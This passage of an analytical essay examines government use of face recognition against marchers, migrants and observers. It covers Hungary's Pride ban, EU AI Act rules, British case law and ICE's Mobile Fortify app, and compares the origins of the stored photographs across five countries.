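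Police banned the Budapest march, but the city's mayor held it as a municipal event in June 2025. Several hundred thousand people came, more than ever before. Police then announced they would not take action against participants, but they investigated the mayor and recommended charges against the organiser of a smaller march in Pécs, who faced up to a year in prison. Face recognition made little difference to either man, since both had publicly announced what they were doing.

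Fining the marchers would have been technically possible. If police had clear pictures of 100,000 of them and an officer spent one minute choosing among the five candidate matches for each, the work would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one officer's working year. At the maximum rate, the fines would total €50 million. The law also let the authorities collect unpaid fines as taxes while appeals were pending. The obstacles were more likely political, because the fines would have fallen on a large part of the capital's population a year before an election.

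The turnout suggests that the threat of identification does not always deter people. The publicity around the ban probably drew some of the crowd, and the crowd's size made punishment seem less likely to each person in it. Some people may still have stayed away, especially those who feared something worse than a fine, such as their family finding out they were gay. Covering their faces would not have been safe, because Hungarian law makes that a crime at a demonstration.

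Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May 2026, and police allowed the next Budapest Pride on 27 June although the ban was still law. Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that a civil liberties lawyer suspects the change of government was the reason. Bayer (2026) reports in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* that parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to soften the child protection law on which the ban rested, but that human rights groups still saw decisive gaps. The power to use face recognition for petty offences comes from a different law, so softening the rules on what children may see does not in itself remove it.

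### What European and British police may do

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first.

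Attending a banned march fits none of these exceptions, so whether Hungary's system is legal under the Act's ban depends on whether it counts as live. The Act defines live identification as happening "without a significant delay". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. EDRi argues that Hungarian police can connect directly to the system during a demonstration and identify people without such a delay. ECNL's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) describes a joint appeal by three campaign groups asking the EU to protect the Pécs marchers from the system.

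The argument is persuasive for a search made while people are still marching. But EDRi was inferring from the text of the law how police would work, and had asked them for confirmation. If officers waited until Monday to search video of a Saturday march, the ban would probably not apply. The Act has separate rules for later searches, which in many cases require approval by a court or other authority, but these rules are among the high-risk duties that the Commission has proposed to postpone. This is a serious gap, because someone fined a week after a demonstration has as much reason to avoid the next one as someone stopped on the day.

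British police began using live face recognition without a law written for it, relying on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned while he was shopping and again at a protest. The judges found that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

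Forces then adopted more detailed policies based on national police guidance, which requires a senior officer, not a judge, to authorise a deployment. The Met has since won a judicial review of its policy. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

British police can also search stored pictures after an event, and they now draw on more sources of pictures. In 2025 Privacy International and Big Brother Watch reported that police searches of the passport database had risen from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023. That is still a small number for a whole country, but people need a passport to travel, so they can't reasonably avoid supplying the photograph.

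### The United States: from the border to the street

Agents from ICE and CBP, the US immigration and border agencies, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces on city streets. The app returns the person's name, biographical details and any deportation order. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025.

The app relies on a matching system that CBP built to check travellers. 404 Media reported that it could search about 200 million images, including photos of people entering or leaving the country. In its list of AI systems, the Department of Homeland Security named the supplier as NEC, the Japanese company that does well in NIST's tests.

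The department defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful and accurate way to check identity and immigration status. It says the app uses a high match threshold, searches only limited CBP immigration data and doesn't draw on social media. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes the app as reaching a wide array of government databases. Both accounts may be right if the app matches faces against border photographs and then uses the resulting name to look up other records. Neither account suggests that companies supply the photographs the app searches, although ICE can separately search web photographs through its Clearview contract.

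CBP's matching service also checks passengers' faces at airline boarding gates, including those in Zuboff's Delta example. A service that made boarding slightly faster became the basis of a tool for stopping people in the street, though the government supplied the reference photographs for both.

#### Minnesota and the people agents scanned

In early 2026 the department sent thousands of agents to Minnesota for Operation Metro Surge, which the City of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used Mobile Fortify throughout the campaign and also recorded US citizens, including people observing the operation. This is partly because an agent who doesn't know whether someone is a citizen has to scan the person with the app to find out.

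Gurmu and colleagues are advocates for Black migrants, and some of their evidence on accuracy is weak. They cite a well-known 2018 study of darker-skinned faces, but it tested software that guesses gender, not software that recognises people. NIST's results are a better basis for concern about false matches. But their argument about exposure does not depend on accuracy. If agents choose whom to scan by skin colour, Black citizens will be stopped more often even if the app never makes a mistake.

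Cox notes that the app misidentified one woman twice. According to court testimony reported by 404 Media, agents in Oregon scanned her after detaining her and got two different names.

In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If half of those scans were of people not in the gallery, and the app returned a false match for 3 in 1,000 of them (the rate at which NIST's leaderboard compares algorithms), it would have given roughly 150 people the wrong name. The true number could be much lower if the threshold is as high as the department says, or higher if agents' street photographs are poor.

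How agents act on a false match matters more than the exact error rate. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told him that an agent could treat a match as definitive even if a birth certificate contradicted it. If agents do this, one false match could lead to the detention of a citizen who is carrying proof of citizenship. If agents used the app more cautiously, it could help people, because a correct match might quickly confirm that someone is a citizen or has a visa.

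Agents do not need a warrant to use Mobile Fortify. An internal document published by 404 Media states that people cannot refuse a scan and that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

#### A similar app for local police

In June 2026 Cox reported on another internal document, which sets out a plan to give a related app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. Officers could check someone's immigration status against hundreds of millions of images. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objected that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make, and that the department's privacy review failed to acknowledge the harms.

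The document outlines ICE's intentions but doesn't establish how many agencies have the app. Most people rarely encounter an immigration agent, but if the plan goes ahead, police officers could scan them at a traffic stop or after a burglary. An immigrant who expects police to scan witnesses has a strong reason not to report a crime.

#### Observers who lost their travel privileges

Some observers of immigration raids say they suffered consequences without being arrested. Nicole Cleland, a Minnesota woman who had followed agents in her car, told a court that one of them addressed her by name and said he had face recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds approved travellers through border checks. The timing suggests the two events are linked, but agents could have identified her from her number plate rather than her face.

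In July 2026 three observers sued the US Department of Homeland Security, claiming that it illegally recorded them and then revoked their status in such programmes (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). They base the case on federal privacy law (Wilkins, *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*, 2026).

A separate lawsuit in Maine followed a video in which an agent told an observer that the government had a database and now considered her a domestic terrorist. The department denied having a database of domestic terrorists. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, used court records from Maine to show how ICE's data about a person can feed into CBP's screening. A record made at a protest could therefore affect someone at an airport, which makes the observers'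 account technically plausible but does not prove that this is why they lost their status.

Such links between systems are likely to grow. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE is building a shared layer of data and AI across its enforcement systems and has already deployed 12 AI applications. Sharing records helps an agency catch a fugitive who has given different names to different offices. It also makes repurposing the data routine, because officers no longer have to ask another office for it.

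### Where the stored faces came from

| Place | People sought | Stored faces | Software supplier | Consequence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Uyghurs and other Muslims, and anyone the platform flags | Official identity photographs | State-owned and other Chinese companies | Questioning, confinement to an area, camps | How often faces, rather than cards or phones, identified people |
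| Moscow | Protesters | Probably official records | NtechLab and others | Fines, detention | Police kept no search logs that Glukhin could use |
| Iran | Women without headscarves | Probably the national identity database | Unclear | Warnings, impounded cars, prosecution | Whether face recognition or number plates identified the women |
| Hungary | People at banned assemblies | Identity card, passport and licence photographs | Undisclosed | Fines of up to €500, which police did not seek from Budapest marchers | Whether police ran any searches on marchers |
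| United States | Migrants; allegedly also observers | Border and other government photographs | NEC | Detention, deportation; allegedly loss of travel status | Error rate, and why observers lost their status |

None of the five governments appears to have needed a judge's approval before each search or to have relied mainly on commercially gathered faces. Xinjiang and the United States used companies' software to search official photographs, and Moscow probably did the same. If Hungary ran any searches, it used official photographs, but it has refused to identify the software, so the supplier is unknown. Iran planned to use official photographs, though the evidence that it did so on a large scale is weak.

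The reasons for this pattern are practical. To punish someone, a government needs their legal name and address, or at least a way to find them again. Official photographs are linked to this information more reliably than social media profiles are. Clearview's contracts show that governments will also pay for commercially collected face data, which can fill gaps in the archives.

The pattern fits Lucas's account, in which the state gathers information for its own purposes, better than Zuboff's. If Facebook had never existed, Hungary would still have had its licence photographs and CBP its pictures of travellers. Rules against scraping the web would not have protected the people in either archive. A law that stopped police from using identity photographs to investigate petty offences or peaceful protests would have protected them better.

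The state-centred account is less complete about where the software came from. Except perhaps in Xinjiang, where state-owned companies did much of the work, these governments seem to have bought recognition technology rather than invented it. Competition between companies helped make the technology accurate, and photographs taken from the web helped researchers develop it. Zuboff's argument is strongest here, although nobody has traced particular photographs into any of these five systems.

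The suppliers NEC, CETC and NtechLab do not look much like the surveillance capitalists Zuboff describes. NEC and CETC sell equipment to governments and do not depend on predicting what consumers will click. NtechLab comes closer because of FindFace, but it too was selling identification. Morozov's simpler explanation, that companies sell to whoever pays, fits all three.

The technology itself did little to determine how Hungarian police treated marchers. The same archive and legal power existed in 2025 and 2026, but police banned the 2025 march and threatened fines, then let the 2026 march go ahead. A future government could use the archive against marchers again unless parliament removes the power.
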